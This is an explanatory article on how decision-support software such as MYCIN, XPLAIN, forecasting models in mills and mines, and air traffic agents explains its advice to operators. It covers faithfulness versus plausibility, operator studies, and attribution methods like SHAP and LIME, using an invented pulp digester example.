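# How decision-support software explains its recommendations to operators

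## Operators, recommendations and the reasons machines give

Decision-support software takes in data about a process or a case and makes recommendations to an operator, a trained person who runs the process or handles the case and decides whether to act on the advice. The operator may be a paper mill worker following a chemical process on control room screens, a physician choosing a drug, or an air traffic controller keeping aircraft apart.

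An alarm from the software signals that a reading has passed a limit. A forecast gives the probable future value of a quantity. A recommendation is a suggested action, such as raising a temperature or giving a particular antibiotic. An explanation is whatever the software shows about why it produced any of these outputs.

Operators have practical reasons to want explanations, since they answer for the result and often have their own opinion before the advice arrives. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, cite a field study of a radiology department where AI tools slowed the doctors down. The tools often contradicted the doctors' judgement for reasons the doctors could not see, and the doctors often relied on their own diagnoses instead.

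### An invented case: the digester

A pulp digester is a large pressure vessel that cooks wood chips in hot alkaline liquor to dissolve lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres. The Kappa number measures how much lignin is left in the pulp.

In an invented case, a mill's digester normally yields pulp with a Kappa number of 28. During one shift the software forecasts 32 and recommends raising the cooking temperature by 2 °C, and the operator asks why.

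The question may mean "why 32?", in which case the answer is the readings that raised the forecast. It may also mean "why 2 °C hotter?", and then the answer has to include the target of 28, the other available moves (such as adding more alkali or feeding chips more slowly), the cost of each, and the plant's operating limits.

### Explaining a forecast and explaining an action

Much recommendation software works in two stages. *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) gives the example of a battery operator. A predictive model forecasts electricity prices, then an optimiser takes those prices as given and picks the charging schedule that earns the most. The most popular explanation tools cover only the predictive model. They compute attributions, which are signed numbers for how far each input raised or lowered the forecast. But an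 input can change the forecast a lot without changing the chosen action, and a small change elsewhere can make the optimiser choose a different one.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues show this with a small piece of arithmetic. A system has three yes/no inputs, A₁, A₂ and A₃, each worth 1 when present and 0 when absent. It computes the score

A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

and acts whenever the score is at least 1. With all three inputs present the score is 22. Take away A₃ and it drops to 2, which is still enough, so the system acts as before. Only the removal of both A₁ and A₂ changes the decision. Yet a standard attribution method gives A₃ the largest share of the score, 10 against 6 for each of the others. As an account of the score that is correct. An operator who took it as an account of the action would look in the wrong place.

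An explanation of a forecast can also fail to explain the recommendation, because an action depends on things that the forecast leaves out. A lender may grant a loan to someone with a fairly high probability of default if the interest rate is high enough, but no explanation of the default forecast will include the interest rate. Similarly, if a plant rule capped any single temperature change in the invented digester at 2 °C, forecasts of 32 and 34 might well lead to the same advice of "2", and the reason for that advice would be the cap.

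An operator who questions a recommendation usually has an alternative in mind. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) starts from this point in explaining an optimiser's plan. The user proposes a different plan, and the explanation gives the reasons the optimiser's plan is better. At the digester, the operator might ask, "why not add alkali instead?" A list of the readings behind the 32 would not answer that question.

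### MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW

The problem of explaining advice is older than today's forecasting models. In the 1970s researchers built expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. One of the best known was MYCIN, developed at Stanford to help physicians identify the bacteria behind an infection and choose drugs against them. Some of its rules were for drawing conclusions about the patient, and others were for recommending treatment. *Details of the Consultation System*, a chapter on how the program works, includes a treatment rule that applies when the organism is bacteroides. The rule lists five drugs, each with a number, from .99 for clindamycin down to .27 for carbenicillin.

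MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project's own history, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule the program was working on in LISP code. The group then saw that an English version would be useful to physicians. In 1973 Gorry, a researcher at MIT who had worked on a program for kidney failure, published an essay arguing that such programs must explain their actions in terms a physician can understand, and the Stanford group took this argument seriously. Randall Davis turned the command into WHY and added a companion, HOW. Almost ten years later, a survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were their most important requirement for a program of this type.

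The translation into English was fairly simple because the rules used a small vocabulary. Scott, Clancey and colleagues report in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that every rule consisted of building blocks from a library of 60, each with a template for turning it into words. The program translated a certainty of 800 in the code as "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)". It also kept a history tree, which recorded every goal it had pursued, the rules it had tried for that goal, and whether each rule had succeeded. The program moved up this tree towards the larger goal to answer WHY, and down it towards the evidence to answer HOW.

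In one sample consultation, MYCIN asks fourteen questions about a patient, then prompts the physician to say whether the infection was acquired in hospital. The physician types WHY. MYCIN prints its interpretation of the question, then explains that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists three facts already established: the organism is gram-negative (it fails to hold a standard laboratory stain), it is rod-shaped, and it can live with or without oxygen. It then gives the rest of the rule: if the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. The answer ends with the rule's number, 037.

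When the physician asks WHY a second time, MYCIN gives the next goal, which is to identify the organism, and cites rule 003, which uses the category to help do so. The physician then asks HOW the program established that the organism can live with or without oxygen. MYCIN cites rule 027, which gave .8 for that conclusion and .2 for an organism that lives only without oxygen. When the physician asks HOW it established the gram stain, MYCIN prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

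The great strength of these explanations was that they showed the rule the program was using, and every chain of reasons ended in another rule or in something the physician had typed. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes gaps he found in them when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. A student might want to know why the program considered one hypothesis before another, but often there was no medical reason. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which depended only on when somebody had entered them.

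### Why a trace is not a justification

Clancey's best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. MYCIN could display the rule but held no record of the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A more careful expert would have left the reason out too. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or did so slowly and tentatively. The steps between a rule's condition and its conclusion are the same for every patient, so people who use the rule every day stop going through them.

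William Swartout, at MIT, ran into the same difficulty with another program, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. The Advisor recommended doses and could print a trace, an English record of the steps it had carried out. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) reproduces the trace for a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition. The trace shows that the program added myxedema to one list, removed it from another, and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Much of this is bookkeeping. A physician has to guess from the last step that the dose is about to fall, and the trace does not explain why it should.

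In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the Advisor and ask questions aloud, which he tried to answer himself. One of them asked why the Advisor recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout replied that the patient was due for surgery, and that surgery can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The program's explanation routines could not have given that reply, because the programmer uses the medical reason when writing the code, but the code runs correctly without it. Swartout compares this to a cook following a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

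A trace records only what the program did. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, defines justifications as explanations of why a system's actions are reasonable in terms of the principles of the domain, which here is medicine. If nobody has stored those principles, better English will not turn a trace into a justification, because there are no principles to translate.

Swartout's remedy, a system also named XPLAIN, was to have one program write the Advisor and keep a record of its reasons while doing so. It worked from two bodies of knowledge:

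- The domain model held facts about causes. Low potassium in the blood makes parts of the heart more likely to set a rhythm of their own, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. High calcium does the same, and so does digitalis.
- The domain principles held general methods. One of them runs roughly like this: if some finding adds to the danger of a drug, check for the finding, and give less of the drug where it is present.

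The program-writing component searched the domain model for findings that fitted this principle and found two, low potassium and high calcium. It wrote code to check for each and saved the match. When a physician typed "why" at the request for a potassium level, XPLAIN used the saved match to print the causal chain from low potassium through the disturbed rhythm to the smaller dose. The old Advisor's response to the same kind of question stated that its top goal was to begin therapy and that it was now checking sensitivities.

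An easier option was to write the explanations in advance and attach one to each part of the program. Swartout objected that people can change the code and forget to update the text, which then describes something the program no longer does. XPLAIN's explanations came from the same record as its code, which largely removed that risk, but somebody first had to write down the causal facts and the methods. XPLAIN reproduced major portions of one dosing program, which does not show that the approach would scale.

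The quality of a justification also depends on the quality of the domain knowledge behind it. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey writes that he had originally treated the justification of a rule as objective documentation of why the rule is correct. He had come to see it as a design rationale, a record of why people built the model as they did, and he accepted that any number of rationalisations can be made for or against the same rule.

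The gap that Swartout described is wider for models that learn from data. A programmer knew why the Advisor should cut the dose, even though the program did not contain the reason. But no one ever had a reason for each number in a trained forecasting model. Any justification for the model's advice therefore has to come from what engineers or physicians know about the domain, and it may have little to do with what the model computed. In the invented digester case, "hotter liquor dissolves more lignin" is a sound justification for raising the temperature, but it is equally true on every other shift, so the operator cannot learn from it what was different about this one.

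### What explanations are for

Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, a 1982 paper from the Stanford group, give four functions that good explanations serve in a consultation system:

1. They let developers examine the program's reasoning when errors turn up during construction.
2. They assure users that the reasoning is logical, which makes users more willing to accept the system.
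3. They may persuade users that unexpected advice is appropriate.
4. They can educate users where their knowledge is weak.

The list mixes purposes that need a true explanation with purposes that do not. A developer looking for an error needs to know what the program did, and a false explanation would lead them to look in the wrong place. But reassurance and persuasion succeed when the user accepts the system or its advice, which a plausible false explanation can achieve as well as a true one. The danger is greatest when the advice is unexpected. A disagreement between a trained operator and the software is a sign that one of them has made a mistake, and a persuasive explanation pushes the operator to accept the software's advice regardless of which one is wrong.

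Education falls somewhere in between. Clancey describes how medical students learned to think of "bacteria eating glucose" to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biological research has discredited the story, but the diagnostic rule still holds, and the story still helps students remember it.

An explanation can legitimately aim to persuade. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, by the MYCIN group, points out that physicians are morally and legally responsible for their actions, so they need to understand a recommendation, and sometimes need to be persuaded of it, before they act on it. But whether an explanation is persuasive is a separate question from whether it is true, and it helps to have different words for the two qualities.

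### Faithful, plausible and grounded

The standard definitions of "faithful" and "plausible" come from research on language-processing software. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. People can find an explanation convincing even when it misrepresents the model's reasoning or the model's output is wrong.

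An individual statement is grounded if a reader can trace it to recorded data or to a computed result. For text that a language model writes from source material, *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses a similar definition, based on how well the cited material supports the text and whether the text adds unsupported claims.

The invented digester can show all three. Suppose that the forecast rose to 32 because the cooking liquor was low in alkali. Suppose also that the chips happened to be wetter than usual, and that chip moisture had no effect on the forecast. The software then displays this sentence:

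*Kappa is heading for 32 because wet chips are diluting the cooking liquor.*

The sentence is plausible, because water in the chips dilutes the liquor, and weaker liquor removes less lignin. It is partly grounded, because the operator can confirm from the moisture reading that the chips are wet. But it is unfaithful, because moisture did not affect the forecast. An operator who believes it may try to fix the chip supply and leave the weak liquor uncorrected.

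Tracing a stated reason to a source therefore does not show that the reason supports the recommendation. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), a test of a language model on aviation safety narratives, measures grounding as the percentage of the model's supporting quotations that occur word for word in the source narrative. A quotation can pass that check and still be irrelevant to the claim it accompanies, just as the moisture reading is real but irrelevant to the forecast.

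Expertise partly protects operators from misleading explanations. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that technical vocabulary may persuade a lay reader while a doctor spots the flawed medicine. But expertise helps people spot bad arguments about their domain, and the sentence about wet chips contains a good one. An experienced digester operator cannot tell from the words alone that the model did not use that argument, and may be more ready to believe it than a novice.

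Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject users' performance as evidence. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, but every highlight would misrepresent what drove the output. An explanation can therefore be useful without being faithful, although these highlights are useful only because someone made them look more sensible when the output was right.

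In the same paper, Jacovi and Goldberg warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies what the model did, so a determined critic can nearly always find a case where the two differ. They propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which kinds of input. They also suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when people rely on it to be a true account, as a judge might with software that predicts reoffending.

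An explanation can be faithful even when the advice is wrong. Suppose that in the invented case the alkali analyser had drifted and the liquor was at full strength. "The low alkali reading raised the forecast" would still faithfully explain the bad forecast, and it would prompt the operator to check the analyser before raising the temperature.

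## Finding out what operators accept as a reason

Operators judge a stated reason against what they already know about the process, and much of that knowledge is specific to one trade or even one plant. Designers therefore need to study the operators' work before they decide what the software should display.

### Site visits, interviews and workshops

*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN, which ran from 2022 to 2025, describes how to find out what operators in places such as pulp mills, mines and power plants accept as a reason. Researchers watch operators at work and ask them about the process, its risks and the systems they already use, including whether those systems are always correct. For each stage of the process, they note what the operators are trying to achieve and what information they need. They then turn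 each need into a question an operator might ask, such as how certain a forecast is. For some sites, the project also started from the plant itself, listing the functions it has to keep up and the limits of safety and efficiency within which operators must stay.

What operators ask for in interviews can change once a workshop gives them something to try out. Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025), in *EXplainable AI Interfaces with (and for) Expert Operators*, interviewed five operators in a paper mill's control room about software that forecasts Kappa. The operators wanted short, direct exchanges with it, much like those with a colleague. The researchers then brought paper mock-ups to a workshop with six operators, including one for rating the software's forecasts. Some of the operators objected that ratings would help only the software and that people would soon tire of giving them. They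 wanted a graph into which they could drag a planned change and see where Kappa would end up. Adjustments to a digester take hours to show in the pulp, and one operator said in a later test, "today we guess a lot".

People also describe their own methods unreliably. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn had 14 Swedish air traffic controllers and trainees solve the same simulated conflict between two aircraft four times. Seven consistently sent aircraft A behind aircraft B. In a questionnaire afterwards, nobody gave that as their preferred solution, and four people preferred the opposite. The researchers say controllers find it hard to explain why they chose a solution, which often seems "obvious" to them. The physicians who could not justify their own rules to Clancey had the same trouble. A designer who relies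 only on interviews may therefore collect reasons that operators don't use in practice.

### The copper mine and the pulp mill

Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tested explanations with eight control room operators at a copper mine and six at a pulp mill. At the mine, a model forecast the results of flotation, in which air bubbles lift copper minerals out of a slurry of ground ore. At the mill, another model forecast the Kappa number, which indicates how much lignin remains in the pulp. Both were Temporal Fusion Transformers, neural networks for data that change over time, which weight each input when making a forecast. The operators saw the forecast, a record of how precise earlier forecasts had been, a matrix of importance scores for the inputs, and graphs of the sensor readings.

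The researchers asked the operators to think aloud as they explored the screen. In a companion paper on the methods, *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) stress that each operator had to describe a display before anyone explained it. If the researchers had explained the displays first, they could have missed how little some operators understood the importance scores.

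Most operators did not understand the matrix at first glance. Those who knew less about AI commonly took a high score to mean that the input would cause a change in the forecast quantity. This is a natural reading for someone who thinks of a plant in terms of cause and effect, but the score only indicates how heavily the model relied on an input. The misreading caused confusion at the mill, where Kappa was one of the important inputs for forecasting Kappa. Its recent values help predict later ones because a slow process tends to stay near its recent values, but Kappa does not cause its own changes, and the score gives the operator nothing to adjust.

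At the mine, the model's inputs included a number that the developers had derived from the day of the month. This number played no part in how the operators understood flotation, and they could not see why the model used it. Some participants understood the matrix well but disagreed with the model's priorities.

While thinking aloud, participants also revealed mistaken beliefs about what the software did. Most participants at both sites believed the model adjusted the important inputs by itself to improve its results. A few thought it could change the process directly, for example by adjusting the chemicals at the mine. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the operators were thinking of their existing automatic controls, many of which do act on the process. An operator who believes this might wait for the software to correct a problem it can only forecast.

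The precision display failed for a similar reason. It showed the ranges where the outcome had tended to fall, but some operators read these as limits that Kappa or copper recovery should stay within. Even after the researchers corrected them, participants generally did not use the display to judge the forecast.

The operators compared sensors instead. They normally plot several readings on one graph and look for patterns that, in their experience, explain a change. They tried to do the same with the prototype, but it could not show all the sensors at once, so they had to find a reading, remember it and scroll to the next. The importance matrix did help them choose which sensors to open first.

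A second test asked the operators to predict the software's output. The researchers covered a new forecast with a piece of paper, left the explanations visible, and had each operator point to where the hidden line would go. Someone who has understood why a model produces its forecasts should be able to do this from the explanations. Only four operators, two from each site, used them. The others turned to the sensors they normally watch and forecast the process themselves. (Brorsson and colleagues give totals of seven and six for this task, which do not match the six and eight people they recruited, so the exact proportion is uncertain.)

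A correct answer in this test can therefore mislead, because when the model and the operator are both right about the process, their forecasts will agree even if the operator understands nothing about the model. Brorsson and colleagues recommend including hidden forecasts that turned out wrong, since an operator who is predicting the process instead of the model will get those wrong. The test turned out to be better at revealing what operators look for. All eight operators at the mine struggled to find the information they needed, and follow-up questions revealed that the display lacked sensors they normally took into account.

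Only fourteen operators took part, and for safety they worked on a separate system in a separate room. The results are good evidence of how operators can misread an importance score, but weaker evidence of what the same operators would do while running a live process on shift.

### Air traffic controllers and Project Bluebird

In the mine and mill studies, the researchers took an explanation the model could supply and tested it on operators. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, started instead from how controllers work. Its software agents propose clearances, which instruct an aircraft to change height or heading. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary findings from sessions in which controllers watched two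 agents handle simulated traffic and commented aloud.

After discussions with controllers, the researchers decided to display the relevant aircraft and the agent's plan. Relevant aircraft are the other traffic that limits what a given aircraft can safely and efficiently do, since aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart. Hawk, the simpler agent, follows rules and marks as relevant any aircraft that risks coming too close. It plans only one clearance ahead, so controllers had to infer its intentions from the clearances it had already issued. Falcon looks for the most efficient plan for an aircraft entering the sector and finds the traffic that this plan affects. It then finds the traffic relevant to those aircraft and optimises all the plans together.

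Controllers first judged whether an agent had picked the right aircraft. In one case Hawk marked a slower aircraft, TomJet, as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers pointed out that the gap was closing at only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. They could judge this because the display showed what Hawk had responded to.

They then asked whether a competent controller would have issued those clearances. Hawk kept giving headings to one aircraft that they thought could have resumed its own navigation. They could not understand why, and called this "over controlling". Falcon's complete plans gave them more information to judge by, but one controller remarked that it was a lot to interpret.

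The displays helped controllers decide whether to trust an agent, and they often decided not to. Procter and colleagues report that the agents frequently fell short of the controllers' standards of good controlling. One controller described becoming steadily more negative as an agent repeatedly failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft. An agent could be safe and easy to understand and still not earn their trust. The paper gives no count of the controllers or their judgements, so readers cannot tell how common these reactions were, but it does make clear that the controllers were checking the quality of the agents' work.

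### Advice that matches the operator's own style

If controllers judge advice against their own practice, they might be more likely to accept software that solves problems as they do. Researchers use the term strategic conformance for how closely the software's solution and the reasoning behind it match the individual's own. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) tested the idea with 16 professional controllers. The researchers built matching advice from each controller's own earlier solutions and disguised the traffic so that nobody would recognise it. The controllers accepted matching advice more often than advice that did not match, agreed with it more and responded to it faster.

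Even so, the controllers rejected their own solutions 25% of the time when they believed a machine had produced them. The researchers looked for the cause in the follow-up with 14 Swedish participants. They told five experienced controllers that some advice came from a human colleague and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice, which left only one rejection to explain, and two people admitted accepting advice they disagreed with. In a questionnaire, the controllers rated the "human" solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical. The nine trainees accepted 78% of matching advice and 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small group. Westin and colleagues think controllers may have rejected their own solutions because they don't always solve the same conflict the same way.

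*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, a larger study, found a more complicated pattern. Westin, Borst and colleagues recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32. Each controller received advice modelled on their own solutions, advice modelled on the group's, and advice from an optimiser that ignored their preferences. The advice came with three levels of explanation. The first was a line showing the new heading, the second added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would lead to a conflict, and the third added a written reason, including how far apart the aircraft would pass.

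Controllers did not always agree most with advice that matched their own approach. In one Italian scenario they agreed most with the optimiser, but in one Swedish scenario they agreed with it least. The personal models were weakly supported, because the researchers had to build them from only six solutions per conflict, and many controllers had varied their approach across those six.

More explanation did not raise acceptance either, and in some cases seemed to lower it. Acceptance depended heavily on the margin a controller liked to leave between aircraft. In the other Italian scenario, with the fullest explanation, controllers whose usual margin was close to the optimiser's changed the advised distance by a median of zero, while those whose margin differed more changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. Westin and colleagues suggest that the explanation made it easier for controllers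 to compare the proposed distance with their preferred one. They conclude that an explanation should help a person make an informed decision about the advice, which may well mean rejecting it.

Acceptance is a poor guide to whether advice is good. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, from the same project as the larger study, sorts software by how well it matches the controller and how well the controller understands it. Where the match is high, the imagined controller comments that the software is "doing the right thing", but a match only means the software does what this controller would have done. Westin and colleagues had already conceded that such conformance does not indicate how good a decision is and may sometimes reproduce human errors.

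### What makes a reason credible

Across these studies, four things made software's advice and reasons credible to trained people: a record of accuracy, familiar variables, causal explanations, and signs of professional competence.

At the mine and the mill, a few operators said they would trust the model less if its forecasts did not come true. The paper mill operators also wanted statistics showing whether the software was improving. Yet operators made little use of the display of past precision, which suggests that they learn how accurate software is mainly by using it over time. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023), a review of 48 articles, found that information about a system's limits and possible failures can also increase acceptance.

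A record of accuracy can also make a bad explanation believable. The EXPLAIN Project found that operators often do not distinguish the quality of a model from the quality of its explanations. If a model has forecast well for months, operators may accept whatever reasons appear beside the forecasts. They may also dismiss a faithful explanation of a poor forecast, although it could help them find the fault.

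The evidence on familiar variables and causal form also comes from outside control rooms. For *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care and interviewed six AI experts. The nursing staff wanted explanations that related to the patient and the task and sounded like advice from a colleague. None said they wanted to know how an algorithm worked. The researchers concluded that software for practitioners should answer the question "Why does this make sense?" and derived ten design principles from the interviews and earlier research on explanation.

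Several of the principles concern delivery, such as adapting to the reader's experience and showing a little information at a time. Under those about the reasons themselves, explanations should draw on the profession's own knowledge and practices, show clear causal chains, and use comparisons to explain why the software advises one action and not another. The mock-up screens that illustrate the principles have not been tested with users, and home care nursing is very different from running a digester. Still, the nurses' requests resemble what operators did at the mine and the mill, where they looked for causes among readings they knew.

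The air traffic controllers cared most about professional competence. Although they could see which aircraft an agent treated as relevant and could follow its plan, they marked it down for clumsy controlling. Competence is therefore harder to imitate than familiar vocabulary, at least when operators can see the proposed action and have time to think about it.

None of the four shows that an explanation is faithful. A model with a good record could recommend an action that any competent operator might take and give a causal explanation in familiar terms, and that explanation could still be wrong about what drove the output.

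### The dispute over familiar variables

A claim by Zhang and colleagues puts credibility in direct conflict with faithfulness. They write that an explanation gives operators a basis for assessing the forecast when it features the variables they consider essential, even if those variables do not match the ones the model used.

An operator on shift needs to know whether the forecast is right, and can often judge that without knowing how the model reached it. Given the alkali, temperature and chip readings, an experienced digester operator will make their own forecast, as most participants did when the researchers hid the model's. If the two forecasts agree, the operator has some grounds for confidence, and if they differ, something needs investigating. An explanation that lists past Kappa and the day of the month first helps much less with this, even if it accurately reports what the model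 did. The comparison may even be more useful when the model used different inputs from the operator, because the two forecasts are then less likely to share a mistake.

But the comparison only works if the operator knows whether the model used the evidence on the screen. In the invented example of the digester with the drifted alkali analyser, the software might name chip moisture as the reason because operators care about moisture. The operator would then find the chips wet, take this as confirmation that the model had reasoned well, and leave the analyser alone.

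Project Bluebird shows what such a substitution would hide. The display marked TomJet, an aircraft the controllers would have ignored, and this is how they discovered that Hawk was too cautious. If the designers had marked only the aircraft a good controller would choose, Hawk would have looked more competent than it was. Differences between the software's reasons and the operator's may be the most useful information on the screen.

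There is also little evidence for the claim. The dashboard at the mine and the mill displayed the model's own weights. No operator saw a version with familiar variables that the model had not used, and the study did not measure whether such a version would help anyone tell a good forecast from a bad one. Zhang and colleagues make the claim in a discussion of trust, next to an operator's remark that comparing variables would increase trust in the system. That remark is a good reason to let operators compare variables, but it does not show that they would assess forecasts better if the software gave the wrong reasons for them.

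Meske and colleagues propose a more defensible standard. They distinguish five qualities of an explanation: whether it makes sense to the user, whether it matches the evidence it is meant to represent, whether it is factually true, whether it agrees with accepted professional knowledge, and whether it supports a responsible decision. An explanation may leave out computational steps and secondary factors as long as the rest is correct, but it may never give a reason that the evidence does not support. If nobody can verify an explanation, the software should by default withhold it or mark it as unverified.

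Under their rule, an explanation presented as the reason for a model's output has to match the model, while one that offers general knowledge about wounds or wood pulp has to match the sources of that knowledge. Designers can therefore give operators the familiar readings that Zhang and colleagues want them to have, as long as the screen shows these as information about the process, separate from the reasons for the forecast.

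The rule is harder to apply when the unfamiliar input is the main one. Suppose instead that the analyser is sound, most of the forecast rise to 32 comes from recent Kappa readings, and low alkali adds a little. "Low alkali raised the forecast" would be true, but an operator would probably take it for the main reason. It would be more honest to show that Kappa has been climbing for two hours and that the forecast mostly continues the climb. The alkali, temperature and moisture readings could appear underneath, labelled as current conditions, to help the operator look for the cause.

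## Choosing and computing the reason

Once designers know what operators ask, they have to choose a calculation that answers it. At the invented digester, the operator may ask five questions that each need a different calculation: which rule applied, which readings raised the forecast, what would have kept it at 28, when the mill last had a shift like this one, and why the software advised 2 °C and not 4.

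### Rules and procedures

Rule-based software can report which rule it applied and which facts triggered it, as MYCIN did. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Mallard, a program with a ranked set of strategies based on how expert controllers keep aircraft apart. When Mallard predicts a conflict, it identifies the type and tries a strategy that fits, such as moving both aircraft into parallel lanes or having one climb while the other descends. It links every instruction to a manoeuvre and to the condition that triggers it, so a controller can find out why the program proposed a turn and why at that moment.

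This kind of record shows which procedure applied, but not that the procedure suits the case. Kent and colleagues point out that earlier rule-based agents generally treated a standard manoeuvre as safe whenever the aircraft were in a familiar arrangement, although resolving one conflict can create a worse one later. Mallard therefore simulates up to an hour of traffic before it accepts a plan, with variations in the wind, slow pilot responses and lost radio contact. The controller gets the rule and the test result, which together are a better reason than the rule alone. So far, the team has tested Mallard only in simplified scenarios.

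### Shapley values and SHAP

A trained forecasting model usually has no readable rules to report, so developers often compute attributions instead. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, one of the most widely used methods. SHAP divides the difference between a given forecast and the average forecast among the model's inputs. It does this using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its players.

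To find the Shapley value of one reading, imagine giving the model its readings one at a time and noting how far the forecast moves when that reading arrives. The movement depends on which readings the model already has, so the calculation repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. In symbols, the value for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

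Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the forecast to expect when the model has only the readings in S, so the second bracket is the change when reading i joins them. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. (The exclamation mark means a factorial: 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.)

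Suppose the model for the invented digester has four inputs: cooking temperature, chip moisture, alkali charge (how much alkali the mill adds) and residence time (how long the chips stay in the vessel). Its average forecast is a Kappa of 28.0. With only today's temperature, the expected forecast is 30.0. With only today's moisture it is 29.5, and with both it is 32.3.

If the temperature arrives first, it adds 2.0. If it arrives after the moisture, it adds 2.8, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.4. The moisture adds either 1.5 or 2.3, which gives 1.9. Suppose the other two readings have the same effect in any order, with the alkali charge subtracting 0.6 and the residence time adding 0.3. The complete account is then:

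28.0 + 2.4 + 1.9 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 32.0

SHAP values always add up to the forecast in this way. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that do so and also meet two other conditions: a missing input must receive zero, and an input's attribution must not fall when a change to the model makes that input matter more.

Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so SHAP programs fill the gaps with values from past data and average the results. The number of possible groups of inputs doubles with each added input, from 16 for four inputs to more than a trillion for forty, so the programs usually test a sample of groups and estimate the rest.

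How a program fills in missing readings affects the explanation. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) compare two approaches in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. A conditional method uses only values that fit the known readings. It can credit an input the model ignores, because that input may help predict one the model uses. An interventional method fills in values without regard to the known readings. It never credits an unused input, but it may run the model on combinations that could not occur, such as a hot digester with no steam flowing.

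*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) tested both approaches on a model that predicts loan defaults. The researchers ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, then set the top ones to their average, one after another. This lowered the predicted risk far more when they used the interventional ranking. For an operator who asks why the model forecast 32, the interventional approach is usually the better choice, because chip moisture should get no credit if the model did not use it.

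Developers cannot avoid such choices. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They ask researchers to report the ones they made. The most useful assumption to show an operator is the baseline. "+2.4 compared with an average shift" is clearer than "+2.4" and shows that the figure depends on the comparison.

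### How LIME differs

LIME, an older method described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), uses only the model's behavior on cases close to the one being explained. The program makes many variations of the case, for example by deleting words from a text, and runs the model on each one. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the variations nearest the original and often allowing only a few inputs. The formula's coefficients are the explanation.

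For sensor data, a developer can vary the readings by small random amounts. LIME's coefficients then approximate how the forecast would respond to small changes from the current readings, whereas SHAP accounts for the whole difference between this forecast and the average one. LIME's coefficients don't necessarily add up to the forecast. If the model's response is strongly curved even near the current readings, a linear formula may not describe it accurately. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the user the result.

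A program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism was right 94% of the time on test data, but LIME's attributions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Anyone who knew the subject could see that the program would do badly on other text.

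### What the temperature's +2.4 does not show

In the invented case, temperature has the largest attribution and the software recommends raising it. The attribution does not support the conclusion that the digester is too cool or that more heat will lower Kappa.

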